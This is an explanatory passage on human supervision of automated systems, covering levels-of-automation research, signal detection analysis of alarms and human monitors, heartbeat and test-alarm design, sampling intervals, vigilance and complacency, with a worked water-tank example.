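tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Suppose an experiment compares three levels of automation, and performance improves with each higher level. In all three pairs of levels, the higher level has the better performance, so Kendall's tau is 1. If one pair is reversed, tau is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or 0.33. A tau of −1 would mean that performance always fell as automation rose.

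Across the experiments, tau averaged 0.51 for performance while the automation worked, −0.34 for manual performance after it failed, and −0.29 for situation awareness. More automation therefore tended to improve performance in normal operation and worsen it after a failure. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall.

The trade-off was much steeper in six experiments that compared a computer that only supplied or analysed information with one that also chose the action. Tau was 0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. This suggests that a supervisor who may have to take over should keep some role in choosing actions. The −0.90 is less reliable than it looks, though, because only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown.

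Individual experiments also differed a great deal. In Endsley and Kaber's experiment, tau for recovery was only 0.025, so there was almost no trend from the bottom of their scale to the top. Their students' recovery depended on which functions the computer had taken over, and a level's number did not reliably indicate which functions those were.

### Students and nuclear operators

Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study operators in realistic simulators, doubt that the results apply to complex workplaces. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pick out the four experiments with other participants and add a then unpublished one of their own. It tested licensed nuclear power plant operators in a full-scale simulator, with four levels of automation for their operating procedures.

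| Participants | Tau, performance while automation worked | Tau, situation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Military personnel doing an unfamiliar job | −0.816 | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel, futuristic scenarios | 0 | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | 1 | Not measured |
| Nuclear operators | 0 | 1 |

The first column of results averages about 0.04, compared with 0.51 in the meta-analysis. The nuclear operators' situation awareness rose with the level of automation, and the effect was large. This contradicts the overall trend but resembles what Endsley and Kaber found among their students.

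These results weaken the claim that more automation reliably improves performance, or reliably reduces awareness, among professionals. They provide little evidence about recovery, since only one of the five groups, the air traffic controllers, has a result for it, and that result is a zero. This method also produces zeros easily, because a small experiment may miss a real difference and be scored as a tie.

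Jamieson and Skraaning replied to an article by Kaber, who had himself become dissatisfied with the evidence. By their account, he accepted that the results of individual experiments conflicted and that researchers should move from artificial tasks to the problems of real designers. But he wanted to keep the levels and make them more detailed. He called them "handy" and argued that researchers should be reluctant to discard the best thing they could offer designers before they had a replacement.

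Jamieson and Skraaning think the lack of a replacement is a poor reason to keep a theory that predicts badly. They suspect that the concept itself is at fault and that finer distinctions won't fix it. They also doubt, as another researcher did in 1985, that anyone will ever collect enough data on human performance to make such predictions work. When Kaber said the modelling of levels was in its infancy, they replied that it was "a 65-year old infancy", counting from a 1951 list of what people and machines each do better.

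Sheridan, whose scale had started much of this debate, also commented. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes him as saying that a science of dividing work between people and automation "may be an unachievable objective". He expected the design of large systems to keep relying mostly on experience, art, and trial and error. John Lee, another commentator, thought that looking at a design from several perspectives might help more than refining the single question of who does what.

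### What designers can do with a scale

Johnson and colleagues raise objections to the scales that better data would not resolve. One is that Sheridan and Verplank's table was about "a single elemental decisive step", but later researchers applied it to whole systems, in which different steps have different levels. The tank's valve and its set point have different levels, and a refinery has hundreds of valves. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than he and his colleagues expected.

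Another objection is that a higher level need not give the computer more power. A computer that lists the options ranks below one that chooses among them, but it makes much of the decision in practice if the person can't find out what it left off the list.

Many roboticists use the word "autonomy" for the same scale, which adds to the confusion. A machine that can do a whole job unaided, but only when a person tells it to, is fully autonomous in doing the job and not at all autonomous in deciding when to do it, and a position in the middle of the scale describes neither fact.

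Johnson and colleagues also find that the levels treat work as a sequence of turns, although people and machines usually work at the same time. At level 6, the person has to follow what the computer is doing to be able to stop it. Sheridan and Verplank list the basic acts as requesting, getting, selecting, approving, starting and telling, but leave out stopping. Johnson and colleagues would have a designer list what the person and the computer need from each other at each step. At level 6, the person needs the computer's reasons and degree of confidence before approving an action, and the computer needs the person's preferences and constraints.

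Some engineers tried the scales and gave them up. A report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, quoted by Jamieson and Skraaning, describes several airlines that wrote rigid levels of automation into their policies. The levels did not form a single order from low to high, because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in many combinations. The airlines later let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, the speaker asked whether anyone had found the levels useful, and nobody had.

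SAE, an engineering standards body, adopted a six-level scale for driving automation, which Kaber cites as evidence that such scales are useful. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the scale covers steering and speed but leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, which also affect steering and speed. The scale is a simplification that the car industry agreed on, and they are not sure how well it will serve designers and regulators.

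The scales are easier to defend as a way to describe a design than as a way to predict how well people will work with it. The MD-11 project found that the aircraft's automation rarely did any planning, and it needed no theory of human performance to do so. The ten levels can likewise help describe the water tank's design. An engineer who writes "the system will adjust the set point automatically" has not decided whether the supervisor must approve the change, may cancel it or will only find it in a log, and the scale lists all three possibilities. To find out which will lead to the fewest overflows, the engineer still has to test them. Johnson and colleagues also complain that the designer can only build one version, try it, then build another and compare.

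### What a level leaves out

Even an accurate rating omits much of what a supervisor's usefulness depends on. Endsley and Kaber's scale distinguishes a system that someone monitors from one that nobody does, but "Both" in the monitoring column shows only that a person is assigned to monitor alongside the computer, not whether they do it. A system is at level 9 whether its supervisor compares the flow meters with the level display or reads a newspaper instead.

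A level of automation also doesn't specify where the person is or how fast they can act. Suppose the tank's supply valve jams, so 20 litres a second keep flowing in while the factory draws only 12. This time the transmitter works, and the alarm sounds when the water reaches eight metres. The water then rises 1.44 metres an hour and reaches the rim after about 83 minutes.

A supervisor at the control station can send someone to close a hand valve with perhaps an hour to spare. An on-call engineer who lives forty minutes away can also prevent the overflow, unless waking them takes more than about forty minutes. If nobody is due until the morning, the tank overflows. The controller and the monitor have the same ratings at all four stages in each case.

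The limited time for a veto at level 6 raises the same difficulty. Ten minutes is plenty for someone at the screen, but someone asleep at home would learn of the action only after it had happened, as at level 7.

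## What a person adds to an automated monitor

A supervisor and the tank's alarm program together may catch fewer faults than the program would alone, though the engineer who pairs them probably expects them to catch more. The result depends on how often the supervisor dismisses a true alarm and how often they find a fault that raised no alarm. Signal detection theory is the usual tool for working this out, and it can measure the performance of a person, a machine or the two together on a common scale, as Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) point out in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*.

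### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

In its basic form, the theory assumes that a fault is either present or absent and that the monitor either raises an alarm or doesn't, which gives four outcomes.

| | Fault | No fault |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Hit | False alarm |
| Silence | Miss (a silent fault) | Correct rejection |

The *hit rate* is the share of faults for which the monitor raises an alarm. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of fault-free periods in which it raises one. The false-alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false, which can be far larger.

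Suppose interference makes the tank's level reading jump about by half a metre. If an engineer moves the high-level alarm from 8.0 metres to 8.5, most of the false alarms disappear, but the monitor will also miss some real rises, or catch them late. Lowering the threshold to 7.5 metres has the opposite effect. Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. Reducing both takes a better sensor or a better program, and the theory measures this quality separately, as *sensitivity*:

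d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the mean of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A monitor with a hit rate of 0.99 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02 has a d′ of about 4.4. A monitor that sounds at random has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so its d′ is 0.

### How many alarms are real

Divide the tank's running time into hours. Let p be the chance that a fault occurs in a given hour, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate. The chance of a true alarm in that hour is p × h, and the chance of a false one is (1 − p) × f. Therefore

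share of alarms that are real = ph ÷ (ph + (1 − p)f)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 0.001 (a fault about every six weeks), h is 0.99 and f is 0.02. The formula gives 0.00099 ÷ (0.00099 + 0.01998), or 0.047, so about one alarm in 21 is real.

The monitor is good by most standards, yet the supervisor answers 20 false alarms for every true one, because fault-free hours outnumber faulty ones by 999 to 1. A perfect hit rate would hardly change that ratio, but halving the false-alarm rate would make about one alarm in 11 true.

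### Two detectors in a row

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed this arrangement for automated factories, flight decks and power station control rooms. The automated monitor makes a preprogrammed decision about the state of the process. Once alerted, the person can examine the data, confirm or reject that decision, and act. Sorkin and Woods treat the monitor and the person as two detectors in a single system.

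A simplified version uses two more quantities, the chance a that the supervisor acts on a true alarm and the chance d that the supervisor notices a fault the monitor misses. The pair deals with a fault when the monitor catches it and the supervisor acts, or when the monitor misses it and the supervisor finds it.

share of faults the pair deals with = h·a + (1 − h)·d

If the same monitor has h at 0.99, and a is 0.9 and d is 0.3, the monitor and supervisor together deal with 0.891 + 0.003, or 0.894, of the faults. If the engineer had connected the alarm directly to a motor that closes the supply valve, the monitor alone would have dealt with 0.99 of them. The figure is lower with a supervisor because the supervisor dismisses about one true alarm in ten and has almost no silent faults left to find.

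The supervisor can reject false alarms here. Suppose they act on only one false alarm in ten. Over 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, the automatic valve would shut off the supply needlessly 1,998 times, and the supervisor about 200 times. But the pair would miss about 11 of the 100 faults, while the automatic valve would miss one. On these figures, the supervisor is worth having unless a missed fault is worse than about 190 needless shutdowns.

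With a worse monitor, looking around during the silence becomes more valuable. If h is 0.8 and the other figures stay the same, the pair deals with 0.72 + 0.06, or 0.78 of the faults. A supervisor who answers alarms but never looks at anything else deals with only 0.72. Even 0.78 is slightly below what the automatic valve would achieve, though. The pair catches more than the monitor alone only when

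(1 − h)·d > h·(1 − a)

A supervisor increases the number of faults caught only if they find more faults that the monitor missed than true alarms they wrongly dismiss. If they accept 90% of true alarms and find 30% of the faults the monitor misses, this happens only when the monitor's hit rate is below 75%.

### The best threshold for the pair

The formula treats a as a fixed number, but a supervisor who has answered 20 false alarms in a row may respond differently to the next one. Sorkin and Woods found that the whole system's performance depends heavily on how the person's way of monitoring interacts with the monitor's threshold. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the best balance of hits and false alarms for the monitor alone. According to Sorkin and Woods's analysis, that threshold will not give the best performance for the monitor and the person together.

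Comparing two settings of one alarm program can show why. Both have a d′ of about 4.4, so they differ only in threshold. All the numbers are again invented, including those for the supervisor's reaction to false alarms.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Alarms that are real | 1 in 21 | About 1 in 3 |
| Faults the monitor misses, out of 100 | 1 | 7 |
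| True alarms a busy supervisor acts on | 70% | 95% |
| Silent faults the supervisor notices | 30% | 30% |
| Faults the pair deals with, out of 100 | 70 | 90 |

A designer who looks only at the monitor, and considers a missed fault 500 times as bad as a false alarm, should choose the lower threshold. With the higher threshold, the monitor misses six more faults, which is as bad as 3,000 false alarms, and raises only about 1,800 fewer false alarms. But the monitor and supervisor together do better with the higher threshold, which also interrupts the supervisor only about a seventh as often.

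The result in the table depends on the gap between 70% and 95%. A supervisor with nothing else to do might answer every alarm carefully at either setting, in which case the lower threshold would be better. Sorkin and Woods therefore advise designers to adjust the monitor to the operator's workload, and expect large gains from doing so.

People also combine an alarm with their own judgement less well than is mathematically possible. A supervisor should need less evidence than usual to conclude that something is wrong after an alarm, and more when there is no alarm. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier research suggesting that people shift their standard of evidence in the right direction, but by too little. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants used an aid that had a d′ of 3 and also showed its level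 of certainty. They still did poorly, and used the aid's information less efficiently than pairs of people use each other's.

### Why silent faults need separate information

The quantity d is the chance that the supervisor notices a fault that the monitor has missed. It can be much lower than the supervisor's chance of noticing faults in general.

Suppose the monitor catches 80 of 100 faults, and a supervisor working without it would catch 60. If their errors are independent, the supervisor finds 60% of the 20 faults that the monitor misses, which is 12. But if both rely on the same level reading, the supervisor's 60 may all be among the monitor's 80. In that case, the reading doesn't show the 20 faults that the monitor misses, and the supervisor finds none of them. Sorkin and Woods allow for this overlap by assuming that the person and the monitor watch "partially correlated noisy channels".

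In the extreme case, a supervisor's screen shows only a list of alarms. An empty list looks the same whether the tank is operating normally, the transmitter has stuck, or the alarm program has crashed, so even an alert, experienced supervisor can't infer a fault from it.

To raise d, the supervisor needs information that doesn't fail for the same reason as the monitor's. The tank's flow meters, a technician with a dipstick, or a call from the factory saying it has cut its draw can provide it. A second display of the same transmitter's signal adds nothing. A second transmitter helps if the first one sticks, but less if the two share a cable or power supply. The three alarms at Buncefield had the same weakness because they shared a gauge.

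Even good information raises d only when somebody looks at it, and attention tends to fade over a long watch.

### Acting on alarms and relaxing in silence

Joachim Meyer, an engineer who studies warnings, distinguishes two ways of depending on a monitor. *Compliance* means acting when an alarm sounds, and *reliance* means taking no precautions while the monitor is silent. The distinction came from an experiment in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), in which participants did not make the best use of a warning system, whether or not its warnings were valid. Meyer later developed the distinction into a general analysis in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*.

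A supervisor can reasonably do a lot of one and little of the other. In the tank illustration only one alarm in 21 is real, so acting on every alarm without checking would be wasteful. But a silent hour conceals a new fault only about once in 98,000 hours, so there seems to be every reason to relax. If the hit rate falls to 0.8, the figure becomes one in about 4,900. (A silent fault can also persist for days once it has started, so these figures overstate how safe the silence is.)

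In principle, false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether the two effects are separate in practice. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while also watching a deliberately awkward gauge. They had to work out whether its value had left a permitted range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800, and press a key if it had. The value left the range in 40 of the 80 trials that counted.

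One group of students had no help. The other groups had an aid that spoke the word "one" when it detected a failure. One version of the aid made no errors. Another announced all 40 failures but also gave false alarms in 32 of the 40 normal trials. Another gave no false alarms but announced only eight failures. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

| Aid | d′ of student and aid together | Average response time | True alarms accepted |
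|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 s | |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 s | 96% |
| Prone to false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 s | 93% |
| Prone to misses | 2.61 | 0.88 s | 100% |

The students whose aid gave false alarms did worse than students with no aid. They still accepted 93% of the true alarms, but slowly, which suggests that they checked the gauge first. They also accepted 35% of the false ones.

The miss-prone aid did much less damage. Its users found 95% of the failures it missed. In the formula for the pair, h is 0.2, a is 1.0 and d is 0.95, so student and aid together caught 96% of the failures, as many as with the perfect aid. But these students made more errors in the joystick task than the unaided students did, and they reported a failure in 18% of the normal trials.

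A d of 0.95 is far above the 0.3 in the tank illustration, and the experiment made it easy to reach. The gauge was on the same screen and didn't depend on the aid, the students knew that the aid missed failures, and half of all trials contained a failure. The screen also flashed green or red after every trial, so the students learned about each miss within seconds. The supervisor of a real tank may never learn of a silent fault that cleared itself.

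The result Dixon and colleagues considered most important was that, in the seconds before any failure or alarm, the false-alarm group did clearly worse on the joystick tracking task than the group with the perfect aid. Because their aid never missed a failure, they could have safely ignored the gauge until it gave an alarm, but they presumably kept looking at the gauge anyway. False alarms had reduced both their reliance and their compliance, whereas misses had reduced only reliance. One explanation Dixon and colleagues offer is that people notice a false alarm at once and find it annoying, but may not notice a miss, so those who hear many false alarms conclude that the whole aid is bad.

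Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) had already seen hints of this with an eye tracker in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. Thirty-nine student pilots flew a simulated drone, searched the ground for targets and monitored the aircraft's gauges, which showed ten failures. Of the two imperfect aids, one gave three false alarms and missed one failure, and the other gave one false alarm and missed three.

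| | No aid | Perfect aid | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time when busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Share of gaze on the gauges when not busy | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |

When the pilots weren't busy, every group detected every failure. When they were inspecting a target, those with the false-alarm-prone aid detected 42% of failures, compared with 92% for those with no aid. After an alarm, pilots with this aid took 16 seconds to look at the gauges, compared with about four seconds in the other two aided groups, and then spent several more seconds checking whether the alarm was true. Pilots with the miss-prone aid looked at the gauges more than anyone else, but this did not improve their detection. With ten failures per pilot and about ten pilots in each group, the exact percentages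 are uncertain, but the gap between 42% and 92% is hard to attribute to chance.

Distrust can also spread from one alarm to another. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, gave 36 people two gauges, each with a separate aid that had its own reliability. The participants seemed to form one overall impression of both aids instead of judging each separately. At the tank, a chattering pump alarm could therefore make the supervisor slower to answer a dependable level alarm.

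People adjust to a monitor's record, though not perfectly. In *Two-detector signal detection analysis of learning to use alarms* (Meyer and Ballas, 1997), participants judged whether a simulated system was working, using a gauge and a warning device that was as sensitive as they were. They adapted to the device's threshold within the first 100 of 500 trials. After that they moved only slowly towards the best strategy, and in some conditions not at all.

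In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) combined results from many experiments and added a third response, *cross-checking*, in which a person consults other information before deciding. People were more likely to act on alarms without checking when more of the alarms were real, and more likely to trust silence when it was more dependable. They cross-checked more when the automation performed worse. Low compliance is therefore less worrying than it sounds, since a supervisor who doesn't act at once may be checking the flow meters. If the supply valve jams, the tank takes 83 minutes to overflow after its high-level alarm, which leaves ample time for a five-minute check. A drone pilot with 30 seconds to report a failure has much less time to cross-check.

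### The 70% rule

Wickens and Dixon proposed in 2007 that an aid has to be right about 70% of the time to be worth having. "Right" here covers both hits and correct rejections:

reliability = (hits + correct rejections) ÷ all cases

One analysis covered 35 comparisons between people with an imperfect aid and people without one. Each comparison was scored by whether the aid had significantly helped, significantly harmed or made no clear difference, and a straight line was fitted to the scores against the aid's reliability. The line crossed from harm to benefit at a reliability of 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77.

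Five years later, the US Federal Aviation Administration wanted to know whether its software for predicting conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show to more controllers. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the agency with stricter criteria, using the size of each effect instead of whether it was significant. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies, they got a crossover at 0.65, close to the original figure. But their confidence interval ran from 0.39 to 0.72, so the crossover could fall almost anywhere between a poor aid and a fairly good one.

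The evidence that an aid could make performance worse also came from only two of the 12 studies, Dixon and Wickens's work on drones and a published version of the experiment with the awkward gauge. Both came from the same research group and used very similar tasks. Without them, the line would never have reached the point where an aid does harm, and there would have been no threshold to report.

Reliability is an odd measure of a monitor when the process it watches rarely fails. The tank's monitor has a reliability of 98%, even though it raises 20 false alarms for every true one. If it were switched off, its reliability would rise to 99.9%, because it would raise no alarms and nothing is wrong with the tank in 99.9% of hours.

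Rein and colleagues had the same problem with the aviation software. When they included many aircraft pairs that were never in conflict and that the software had correctly ignored, its reliability was above the confidence interval. When they left those pairs out, it was below the interval. They would have preferred to set a minimum for the share of alarms that are real, which means more to a controller, but the studies showed no dependable relationship between that share and how much an aid helps.

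The 70% figure is a reasonable warning that a poor aid can be worse than none when people are busy, but an engineer couldn't use it as the minimum standard for an aid on the tank.

### Who watches the monitor

All the formulas so far assume that the monitor is running. If the alarm program crashes, its hit rate falls to zero, and the supervisor hears no alarms, just as when nothing is wrong.

The usual remedy for a crash is a *heartbeat*, a short signal that the program sends at regular intervals to a separate device. Suppose the tank's program sends one every ten seconds, and a small box with its own battery sounds a horn after 30 seconds without one, whether because of a crash, a cut cable or a power failure. But a heartbeat proves only that the program is running. If the transmitter is stuck at six metres, or someone has typed 80 metres as the alarm threshold instead of 8.0, the heartbeat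 continues normally.

A *test alarm* can find some of these faults. A technician deliberately creates the alarm condition and follows the alarm to the person who should respond. The test covers only the steps from where it begins. Typing a level of 8.3 metres into the computer tests the program, the horn and the supervisor, and lifting the float by hand also tests the sensor and the cable. But tests add to the alarms that need no response, and they can leave equipment out of action, as happened with the unsecured test lever at Buncefield.

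How often to test is a matter of arithmetic. If the monitor fails at a random moment between two tests, it stays dead for half the interval on average, so

share of time the monitor is dead ≈ failures per year × years between tests ÷ 2

Suppose an automated monitor fails without warning once every five years. If it is tested once a year, it is not working about 10% of the time, which reduces a hit rate of 0.99 to about 0.89. Testing it monthly reduces that downtime to less than 1%.

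Something also has to check the box that listens for heartbeats. A third device could do that, and a fourth could check the third, but extra devices soon stop being useful. Suppose the alarm program and the box are each down 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons. Both are down together 0.01% of the time, and a third device would reduce this to 0.0001%. But if a flood in the control room would disable all of them, and the room is flooded 0.05% of the time, the third device makes little difference. Moving the box to another building would help far more.

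An engineer can also shorten the chain of monitors by making a failure lead to a safe state. For example, a motor can hold the tank's supply valve open against a spring only as long as heartbeats arrive. If the program, the cable or the power fails, the spring closes the valve without anyone having to notice the failure. The factory then runs out of water, so this design suits the tank only if losing the water supply is better than an overflow. The spring may also rust, so somebody still has to test it.

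Testing the monitor usually depends on a person remembering a date in a calendar, and people forget dates. Some systems check the person in return. Train cabs may have a pedal or button that the driver must press at intervals to keep the brakes off. A tank's monitor could have a similar button, so that the supervisor tests the monitor every month and the monitor checks the supervisor every 20 minutes. Each would then expose the other's failure, unless both failed together. The button has the same weakness as a heartbeat signal, because a supervisor can press it on time all night without looking at the flow meters.

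## How often the supervisor looks, and what long watching does

Comparing the flow meters with the level display takes a supervisor away from other work for a few minutes, but a supervisor who never compares them may not learn that the transmitter has stuck until the tank overflows. In 1970 Sheridan published a procedure for finding the best interval between looks.

### Information that goes stale

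In Sheridan's model the supervisor looks at the process, resets the controls to suit what they see, and waits. The new setting is as good as they can make it just after the look, and gets steadily worse as the process drifts. Another look would put it right, at a cost. The procedure estimates what a look is likely to be worth before anyone takes it, averaging over everything it might reveal. It then picks the interval with the highest average payoff:

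payoff per hour = (expected payoff over the interval − cost of one look) ÷ length of the interval

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone sets the tank's inflow by hand to match what the factory draws. The draw wanders, so the mismatch tends to grow between looks. It costs nothing just after a look, $2 an hour after one hour, $4 an hour after two, and so on, which adds up to T² dollars over an interval of T hours. If each look costs $4, the average total cost is 4/T + T dollars an hour. This is lowest, at $4 an hour, when the person looks every two hours. Looking every hour or every four hours costs $5 an hour.

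But the factory's draw stays within a certain range, so suppose the mismatch never costs more than $6 an hour. A supervisor who leaves the inflow at its usual rate and never looks loses $6 an hour. If each look costs more than $9, no schedule of looking can reduce that loss without costing more than it saves.

In *Supervisory sampling and control* (Sheridan and Rouse, 1972), participants predicted a randomly varying signal at their own pace. Their score combined a penalty for sampling with the squared error of their settings. They departed from the best strategy in several consistent ways. For example, they were reluctant to choose a long sampling interval even when the best strategy required one.

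Sheridan and Rouse also worked out which kind of signal would have made each person's behaviour closest to optimal. This suggests what the person believes about the process, which helps in judging whether they look too seldom.

### An interval for silent faults

Sheridan's procedure is for deciding when to readjust a working process. A simpler model, not Sheridan's, covers looking for silent faults. Let c be the cost of a look, λ the number of silent faults per hour, and L the loss for each hour a fault goes undetected. If the supervisor looks every T hours, looking costs c/T an hour. On average, a fault starts halfway between two looks, so it goes undetected for T/2 hours.

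cost per hour = c/T + λLT/2

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

best T = √(2c ÷ (λL))

If each look costs $5, silent faults occur once per 1,000 hours on average, and an unnoticed fault loses $1,000 an hour, the best interval between looks is √10, or about 3.2 hours.

| Time between looks | Cost of looking, per hour | Expected loss from faults, per hour | Total |
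|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $5.00 | $0.50 | $5.50 |
| 2 hours | $2.50 | $1.00 | $3.50 |
| 3.2 hours | $1.56 | $1.60 | $3.16 |
| 4 hours | $1.25 | $2.00 | $3.25 |
| 8 hours | $0.63 | $4.00 | $4.63 |
| 24 hours | $0.21 | $12.00 | $12.21 |

Maintenance engineers use the same formula for equipment whose failures only inspection reveals. Rodrigues Dias (2006), in *New Approximate Solutions per Unit of Time for Periodically Checked Systems*, credits the formula to Nakagawa and Yasui and derives a more exact version, which would lengthen the tank's interval by about 18 seconds. He also shows that the precise interval matters little. In one of his cases, an interval 13.6% too long raised the cost by no more than 0.6%. In the simple model, looking twice or half as often as is optimal adds 25% to the cost.

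This tolerance helps because λ is hard to estimate. Silent faults raise no alarms to count, and some clear on their own before anyone finds them. The formula takes a square root, so an estimate of λ that is wrong by a factor of four makes the interval wrong by only a factor of two.

Rodrigues Dias assumes that every inspection finds the fault if there is one. A tired supervisor's look is less dependable. If each look has a chance q of finding the fault, the fault lasts T × (1/q − 1/2) hours on average, and the best interval becomes

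best T = √(c ÷ (λL × (1/q − 1/2)))

When q is 1, this is the earlier formula. When q is 0.5, the best interval falls from 3.2 hours to 1.8, so a supervisor who misses half of what there is to see should look more often. The correction assumes that every look offers a new chance to notice a problem, but reading the stuck level display offers no chance, however often someone reads it.

### When the loss comes all at once

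The formula also assumes that a fault does the same damage every hour. The tank with the stuck transmitter loses nothing for about two and three-quarter hours and then overflows, so a supervisor who looks every 3.2 hours would sometimes arrive after water has spilled.

Here the *safe hold time*, meaning how long the process can go without human help before serious harm or loss, sets the schedule. If it takes a quarter of an hour to close the hand valve, somebody has to notice the fault within about two and a half hours. Each look then catches any fault that began in the previous two and a half hours, so it is worth

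λ × 2.5 × cost of an overflow

With one such fault per 1,000 hours, a $5 look is worthwhile if an overflow costs more than $2,000. Looks at least two and a half hours apart are all worth the same amount, because no two of them cover the same period. The supervisor should therefore look every two and a half hours if an overflow costs more than $2,000 and otherwise, on these figures alone, not look at all.

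In both models, the supervisor should look less often as the automated monitor improves, because λ counts only the faults the monitor misses. The monitor in the earlier illustration caught 99 of every 100 faults on a tank that had one fault per 1,000 hours, which leaves one silent fault per 100,000 hours. At that rate, the square-root formula gives an interval of about 32 hours between looks, and in the overflow model a look is worthwhile only if an overflow costs more than $200,000. A supervisor with such a monitor may therefore find it hard to justify watching the screen all night.

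### Mackworth's clock

These calculations assume that attention takes the same effort throughout a shift. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on anti-submarine patrol missed signals late in their watch. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, built a test that kept only the dullest part of the job.

In an experiment Mackworth reported in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in small jumps, one every second, and had to press a key whenever it made a double jump. The test lasted two hours, with 12 double jumps at irregular intervals in each half hour. People missed about one in six during the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that. Psychologists call this decline in detection over time the *vigilance decrement*, and have since observed it in semi-automated train driving, industrial process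 control and the detection of computer intrusions.

The clock resembles some kinds of supervision more than others. A double jump lasts a moment, so anyone who looks away misses it, but a stuck transmitter stays stuck and can still be caught at a later check. The tank's supervisor only needs to make a careful comparison every couple of hours, which a kitchen timer could prompt, rather than watch the level continuously for eight hours. Continuous attention matters when the evidence disappears quickly or the safe hold time is only seconds, as it can be for a pilot close to the ground.

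### Complacency

Supervisors may also stop checking because they trust the machine. Aviation researchers call this *complacency*. *Lessons Lost Nothing Can Go Wrong Automation Induced Complacency* (2021), from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, quotes a definition of complacency as a lack of vigilance based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". MITRE also describes a questionnaire that measures how prone a person is to complacency.

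People often attribute an accident to complacency afterward, when the claim can be hard to test. MITRE repeats one writer's view that pilots become complacent when they rely too much on automation, citing the crash of an Air Inter A320 near Strasbourg in January 1992. French investigators thought it likely that the crew had meant to select a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but had instead commanded a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. The crew did not notice how steeply they were descending, but the fault probably began with their own instruction to the autopilot.

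The laboratory evidence begins with *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Participants in a simple flight simulator steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with malfunctions on the engine gauges. They had to step in whenever it missed one. Of the 16 malfunctions in every ten minutes, the automation always caught 14 for some participants and nine for others. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and nine every ten minutes.

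After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability detected about a third of its failures, compared with about four-fifths for people whose automation varied in reliability. But when watching the gauges was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied.

The last result helps reconcile this experiment with Sheridan and Rouse's. Their participants had a single task and sampled too often, whereas the people in the simulator had two other tasks and neglected the gauges. How well a supervisor watches may therefore depend as much on the rest of the job as on the automation.

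A power station would not keep using an automatic system that missed two malfunctions every ten minutes. In *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) made the test more realistic by having the automation fail only once in a half-hour session, either early or late. People were more likely to miss the failure if it came late or if they had other tasks to do. In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) used even more realistic levels of reliability in two studies with a manual flight task. People tended to get worse at detecting failures as the automation became more reliable.

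### Moray's objection

Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators divide their attention, thought researchers had been too quick to call supervisors complacent for missing failures. Under the formula for silent faults, a supervisor should look less often at a more reliable system, and someone who looks less often will catch fewer of its brief failures. A supervisor may therefore miss a failure even when dividing attention correctly.

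Suppose an engine fault stays visible for ten seconds and then clears. Suppose also that the pilot's other tasks are important enough that the best schedule is to look at the engine gauge once every 40 seconds. A pilot who keeps to that schedule will catch a quarter of the faults. An experimenter who counts only detections would see a 75% miss rate and might call it complacency, though any other schedule would have made the whole flight go worse.

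The dispute is over the word "unjustified" in the definition. Moray proposed comparing a person's sampling with the best possible sampling. He called people who look less often than they should complacent, those who look more often sceptical, and those who get it right *eutactic*. By this standard, Sheridan and Rouse's participants were sceptical because they were reluctant to wait.

To apply Moray's test, an experimenter has to record when people look at each display. The experimenter also has to know how often faults occur and how harmful it is to miss one compared with neglecting the other tasks. The participants need to know both too, or have enough experience to estimate them. The 1993 experiment recorded detections, which cannot show whether someone looked too rarely or looked and failed to notice the fault.

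One of its results still poses a problem for Moray. The changeable automation missed an average of 4.5 malfunctions every ten minutes, between the two and seven that the constant versions missed. If people had looked only as often as the failures warranted, those with changeable automation should have detected a share between those of the two constant groups. They detected about four-fifths. The two constant groups averaged about a third between them, so neither can have reached four-fifths. Moray could answer that people have good reason to look more often at a changing system, because they need to find out whether it is in a good phase or a bad one.

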